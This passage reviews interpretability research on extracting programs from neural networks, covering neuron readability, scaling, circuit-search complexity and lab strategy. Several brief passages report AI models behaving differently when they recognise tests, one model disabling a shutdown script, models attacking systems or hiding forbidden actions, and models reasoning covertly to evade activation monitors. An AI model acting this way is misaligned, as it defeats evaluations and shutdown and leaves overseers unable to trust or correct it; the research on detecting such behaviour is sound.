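The first test is fairly easy, because distinguishing a passage about Colorado from random text is much simpler than distinguishing it from a passage about Utah. The second is closest to program extraction, since it puts estimates derived from the description back into the network. These estimates leave 27% of the repairable damage caused by removing a neuron. A program would need estimates for all the neurons together, and small errors for each neuron could add up. The third test shows that a description can apply beyond the examples used to write it, though only at the strong end of a neuron's range.

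The detailed figures from Tigges and colleagues all come from one mixture-of-experts model, and that choice may have made single neurons easier to read. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect concepts from one or more neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often almost enough, while classifiers for dense models usually needed several. Cammarata, however, reports roughly similar results for both kinds of model.

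### What a neuron adds to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic studied a neuron's output, the fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

One example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active in a prompt about John the Ripper, a tool for cracking passwords, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automatic description of the neuron's inputs didn't include the name. Only negative activations get through this neuron's gate, so the model adds "John" by subtracting the neuron's vector.

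It is easy to tell what this neuron adds to the output but hard to tell what activates it. The 1 per cent figure is therefore compatible with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated texts. It doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90 per cent, because he counts jobs differently. A program would have to specify both what the neuron adds and the full condition under which it does so.

To read the output vectors, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which translates a vector from the middle of a model into the concepts it represents. The lens averages how later activity responds to small changes at many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions give very noisy results that corrupt this average, and have built an improved version. Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. The outputs kept roughly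 the same meaning across most of the model, which would help extraction because a variable could keep its name from one layer to the next.

Facts were harder to locate. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a single fact wrong. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so a reader could understand what they did, but no single neuron stored the fact. In code, each answer would be a sum of many small contributions, as with addition.

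Readable neurons have practical uses even without a program. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons in open models, chosen by what activates them and what they add, detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better. The neurons could also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

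### Larger models need more neurons per token

The most detailed criticism so far concerns size. inneratom-ai, a group that posted its results in late November 2026, took the 2.9 per cent rise in loss as a limit and measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to stay within it. The group tested 23 open models. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

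| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number of neurons in that share rose about twentyfold. The test may be slightly stricter for larger models, because 2.9 per cent of their lower loss is a smaller amount, but this is unlikely to explain the increase.

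The group also found that the 92.2 per cent figure leaves out part of the model. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When the shared expert is counted, their procedure keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12 per cent for the same loss.

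Routing may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends an expert only tokens about chemistry, all of that expert's neurons will seem to be about chemistry. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

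These results don't contradict Cammarata's estimate, since a neuron can have one clear job even if the model uses many neurons at once. The group plans a labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure directly. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect one-line rule, an extracted program would still need about 286,000 of those lines to predict one token with slightly reduced accuracy.

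### Unfamiliar text and stronger activations

All the descriptions also depend on the text that researchers used to write and test them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability is most valuable where a model does something unexpected, so the tests should include novel patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, strange tokens, system prompts and jailbreaks. A description should also tell us more about the model's behaviour than we could guess from the prompt. The writing test of Tigges and colleagues goes some way beyond familiar text, but it looks for inputs that fit a description, so it wouldn't reveal an unexpected input that activates the neuron for another reason.

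A neuron's effect may also depend on how strongly it activates. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also found two vectors that each steered towards one task but, added together, steered towards an unrelated one. These results show that a description such as "this neuron adds John" may not hold at every activation strength, and that correct descriptions of two neurons may not predict their combined effect. Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so the results don't show how often a model's own neurons behave this way.

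*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studied AlexNet, another early vision network. It found that neurons gave a less complete and less readable account of the network than principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. Cammarata could attribute this to AlexNet's architecture, which is even older than InceptionV1's, but the result shows that readable neurons aren't guaranteed.

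Other researchers doubt how much has changed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* quotes three reactions to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but does not think it changes the big picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, that his findings are not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

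Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be right, though they seem to conflict, because someone could correctly say what almost every neuron does and still be unable to calculate any of the model's answers.

### From readable neurons to a program

Program extraction would benefit from using neurons because the network already computes their values, so nobody has to train a dictionary, choose its size or add error terms for what it misses. Code that calculates every neuron from the formula with g and u is exact by construction, whereas transcoders only approximate the MLPs.

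But the exact code is no shorter than the network, because g and u contain thousands of weights for each neuron. To shorten it, we would have to replace those weights with a simple rule. The description "active on Colorado" is incomplete as a rule because it doesn't specify whether the activation should be 2 or 6 in a particular sentence, or what happens with "Denver". The 73 per cent repair is the best measure so far of how much such a description retains, and it applies to strong activations of one neuron at a time.

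The connections between neurons pose a separate problem. Going by inneratom-ai's figures, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which form around 900 billion pairs of an earlier and a later neuron. The neurons are connected through the residual stream, where even Linsefors expects superposition, so many of the weights between them could be interference even if each neuron is readable. Attention heads also need their own rules.

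Even with descriptions of millions of neurons, we still wouldn't know what the neurons compute together. For example, some neurons involved in addition are readable, but we can't yet tell from them whether a model looks up the last digit or rotates an angle.

Tasks that depend on few neurons are more manageable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. Researchers could try to write a formula for each of these neurons, run all the formulas together inside the model, and measure how often the verb changes.

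## What stops extraction as models grow: the cases compared

Formulas for 100 neurons that control verb agreement would cover one behaviour of one model. The approaches tried so far are similarly limited in network size, training method, inputs or the share of the network they turn into code.

| Approach | Largest networks | Ordinary training | Inputs covered | Turned into code | Measure of agreement | Work left for people |
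|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPS | Small recurrent networks | Yes | Lists of 10 or 20 integers | Whole network | Accuracy on the task | None, except for proofs |
| Proofs for finding a maximum | 1 layer | Yes | Every possible input | Nothing | Proven minimum accuracy | Finding the algorithm |
| Decompiling into RASP | 4 layers | Yes | Random strings of up to 150 tokens | Whole network, with some learned matrices | Same predictions on 90% of inputs | Reading most operations |
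| Discrete Transformer | 4 layers | No | Mostly lists of ten numbers | Whole network | Accuracy on the task | Listing attention patterns to test |
| Sparse models | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | No | Prompts for one task | One circuit, by hand | Loss on the task, predicted errors | About a day per circuit |
| Programs for attention heads | 3 billion parameters | Yes | Mostly simple stories | Where some heads attend | Rise in perplexity | Little |
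| Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | One prompt at a time | Nothing | Changes to features | Labelling and grouping features |
| Studies of arithmetic | 70 billion parameters | Yes | Arithmetic problems | Formulas for 1% of GPT-J's neurons | Performance with the formulas inserted | Proposing the algorithm |
| Descriptions of neurons | 35 billion parameters | Yes | General text | Nothing | Predicted activations, one neuron at a time | Little |

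MIPS, decompilation and the Discrete Transformer convert whole networks into code, but only small ones. In models with billions of parameters, code has replaced only some attention patterns or the inputs to a few neurons, and the model's own weights still compute everything else. No approach has produced complete code that exactly matches a large, normally trained model on a broad range of inputs.

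Exact agreement occurs under narrower conditions. Transformer Programs match their code on every input, and Somani's circuit matches its reference program on a fixed list of prompts. The corrected copy of the model used to build each attribution graph matches the original model on one prompt.

The gap partly reflects what researchers have tried. Huang and colleagues did not run their method on GPT-2 small, and Michaud and colleagues did not run theirs on a transformer, so the table doesn't show that the missing combination is impossible.

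### Costs and deeper limits

Some obstacles are only a matter of computing time, such as the extra computation that sparse models need and the slow proofs for small image circuits. Faster chips and better software would reduce both.

Exponential growth also increases the compute needed for extraction, but adding compute barely helps. Each additional layer of twelve heads multiplies the number of attention paths by 13, so 13 times the compute is only enough to list the paths of a model one layer deeper. Adding one token to the sequences in a state table for GPT-2 multiplies its rows by 50,257. Only methods that don't list every path or sequence, such as writing programs for attention heads, can avoid this growth.

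Other obstacles would remain even with unlimited computing power. An exact program may need to include thousands of small contributions, as with addition, which would make it about as long as the network. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* questions whether anyone can explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to understand. A terabyte of plain text would fill about a million long books. The article also calls it an assumption that AI reasoning consists of specific steps people can follow.

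Pruning cut the full translation of one four-layer network from 16 million lines to three, so size alone doesn't determine whether a short program can be extracted. But that network had learned only to find the most frequent character. A language model also stores many facts, such as state capitals, and most of them can't be condensed into a shorter rule.

Even unlimited computing power wouldn't narrow the explanations to one. An exhaustive search found 45,543 consistent explanations of one tiny network for XOR.

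### How hard it is to find a circuit

Most of these methods have to find the relevant part of a network before anyone can write it as code. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard this search is in MLPs, counting each neuron as a separate part. The basic problem is to find a circuit, no larger than a given size, that still produces the network's output on one given input when all other neurons are removed.

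A network of 1,000 neurons contains about 2.6 × 10²³ possible circuits of ten neurons, too many to try one by one. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the search problem is NP-hard. Under the standard assumption that P differs from NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. This holds even for shallow networks and small circuits. An efficient algorithm also can't guarantee a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest possible.

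The difficulty depends on what the circuit has to do:

| What to find | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit below a certain size that works by itself | NP-complete | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons that overlaps every working circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A working circuit of any size with one neuron known to be essential | Feasible | Unknown |
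| Neurons active on one set of inputs and inactive on another | Feasible | Unknown |

Running a proposed circuit is a quick way to check it on given inputs. The NP-complete searches can be rewritten as logical formulas for SAT solvers, which look for true and false values that satisfy a formula and often work well in practice. But even checking a circuit can be hard when it has to match the network on every possible input, because the checker has to rule out disagreement on all of them. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference partly explains why circuits that pass tests on a dataset often fail elsewhere.

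The fourth search is feasible. If neurons are removed one at a time, in any order, the output must go wrong at some step, because the complete network gives the right output and an empty one presumably doesn't. The circuit just before that step works, but removing the next neuron breaks it. By repeatedly halving the range of steps, a program can find such a step among 1,000 neurons in about ten runs. However, the other neurons in the circuit may be unnecessary.

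According to Adolfi and colleagues, a popular method that removes one component at a time is well suited to finding circuits of this weaker kind. This would explain why its circuits contain unnecessary parts and why its results vary from task to task. Hadad and colleagues also remove one component at a time, so they avoid searching for the smallest circuit, but each of their proofs is slow.

A program can also check for backup routes like the one in Somani's model. It takes a short list of suspected neurons and tests whether removing any combination of them changes the output on a particular input. The list has to be short because the number of combinations doubles with each added neuron, from 1,024 for 10 neurons to about a trillion for 40.

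### Do the worst cases occur in trained networks?

An NP-hardness result concerns the hardest networks of each size, and its proof may use networks built specially to encode a difficult puzzle. Training may never produce such networks. Problems that arise in practice can be easier than the worst case. For example, SAT is NP-complete, but solvers handle many large SAT problems from industry.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far suggests they don't. Circuit-finding methods often disagree and return circuits that don't match the network. This evidence is indirect, because a poor method would also give inconsistent results on an easy problem.

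The theorems apply to single neurons in MLPs, so they also bear on searches for neurons in transformers, which contain MLPs. They show that finding the smallest circuit may take too long, but the network could still contain a short program. Restricted training, as in the Discrete Transformer and sparse models, can make the problem easier by leaving fewer connections to search. An extractor could also return a somewhat larger circuit, if people could still read it.

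### What AI agents change

AI agents that write code and run experiments have already reduced the human work. Hayes and colleagues paid about nine cents per attention head for programs. At that price per neuron, describing all 1.3 million neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model would cost about $117,000, which a large laboratory could afford. Cammarata wants agents to test explanations at this scale and thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

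Agents can also use tools that translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models at Anthropic. One model describes an activation in words, the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. Agents with this tool did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without access to the model's training data.

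The training doesn't explicitly reward true or readable descriptions, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training continued. Even a perfect description only labels one vector, and a program also needs the rule that computes that vector.

Reducing the labour of extraction doesn't shorten the program. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 100 working days to read one-line rules for the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model uses on a single token. An agent could read the rules and answer questions about them, but the person would then have to trust the agent. A verification tool could perhaps check a program that long, as Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal requires, but only if somebody had written a specification.

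Agents also try many more hypotheses than people do, which makes accidental successes more common. If each wrong rule has a 1 per cent chance of passing a test, an agent that tries 100 independent wrong rules has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one that passes. In Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's study, most of the rules that first passed for dense models did so by chance.

Several interpretability methods give plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to a 2009 neuroscience demonstration, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it had not corrected for the large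 number of comparisons.

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty, and test it against specific alternatives. An agent can run such tests, but someone still has to decide which alternatives and inputs would make a test convincing. One check is to give the agent an untrained network and see whether it returns an equally convincing program.

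An agent might also invent a better extraction method, which would matter more than saving labour. The 2026 projects are not yet evidence of this, because their agents worked within procedures that people had designed.

### Two laboratories change their aims

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had turned away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team was disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own, and found that most existing techniques work poorly on large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on related tasks it can test today.

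*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) takes one of its main examples from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, partly because it had become much better at recognising them. To counter this, researchers took the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. In Nanda's view, attempts at near-complete understanding had contributed nothing useful to this work.

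The team had also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Like transcoders, these learn a dictionary of features, but they reconstruct activations instead of imitating a layer. The team expected classifiers built from these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The features were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also warns that findings about toy models and GPT-2 small may not carry over to leading models, because the models are so different. Nearly all the complete programs extracted so far come from networks smaller than GPT-2 small. The team considers near-complete reverse engineering far out of reach, but doesn't rule out eventual success or want everyone to stop working on it. One commenter on the post objected that major scientific discoveries, such as Newton's and Darwin's,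 rarely begin with a plan for how they will be useful.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, which has proved difficult. The team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Anthropic needs to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

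Models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Google DeepMind's team had recommended trying simple methods first, such as reading that reasoning. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script, its reasoning showed that it was confused by conflicting instructions, and after the team clarified them it always complied. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly. Some of its monitors are already based on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. Such a monitor needs to detect a warning sign, which is much easier than reproducing the whole computation.

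### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao (2025) argued for continuing to seek complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, days after Google DeepMind's announcement. Gao works at OpenAI and led the research on weight-sparse transformers, but he was speaking for himself, not the company.

He compares understanding a network's mechanism to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Printing a few values from a faulty program gives only scattered clues. He also expects future AI systems to be very different from today's. If people know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of predicting whether it will work on a new system. He thinks many of the pragmatic methods will eventually fail.

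Gao argues that progress in ambitious interpretability work can be measured. Researchers can replace activations with predictions based on explanations, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and measure how much performance the model loses. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests that he and his colleagues can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. He sees the zero scores as room for improvement, but they also show how far the field is from extracting a faithful program.

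Gao compares an older circuit with newer ones as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers found a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads that explained how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, and it left out the MLPs. The circuits in sparse models explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer circuits because the researchers trained those models to be readable. Gao also acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons in a sparse model are much harder to understand than those in the published circuits.

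He doesn't expect sparse training itself to reach the most capable models. He plans to build a fully readable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and use what researchers learn from it to build a readable GPT-2. Recurring patterns might make each step require fewer resources. This plan would produce new readable models, so extracting a program from an existing model would need another method, such as the bridges between sparse and dense models.

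One commenter on the essay thinks full understanding is unattainable. Answering a question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure could change the answer. Self-repair, in which other components make up for a removed one, makes even tentative answers difficult. Another commenter defends the ambitious approach because pragmatic methods may stop working if developers train models against them, since the models could learn to hide the warning signs. Understanding the mechanism might let developers correct the cause instead, and AI could do much of the work.

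OpenAI has also shown interest in Cammarata's more optimistic view. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI talked with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

A mathematician who commented on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* raised the possibility of partial success, in which researchers find a good explanation for each small region of possible inputs but none that covers them all. In code, this would be a long list of conditions, each with its own short program. The list's length would depend on the number of regions, which nobody has measured for a language model.
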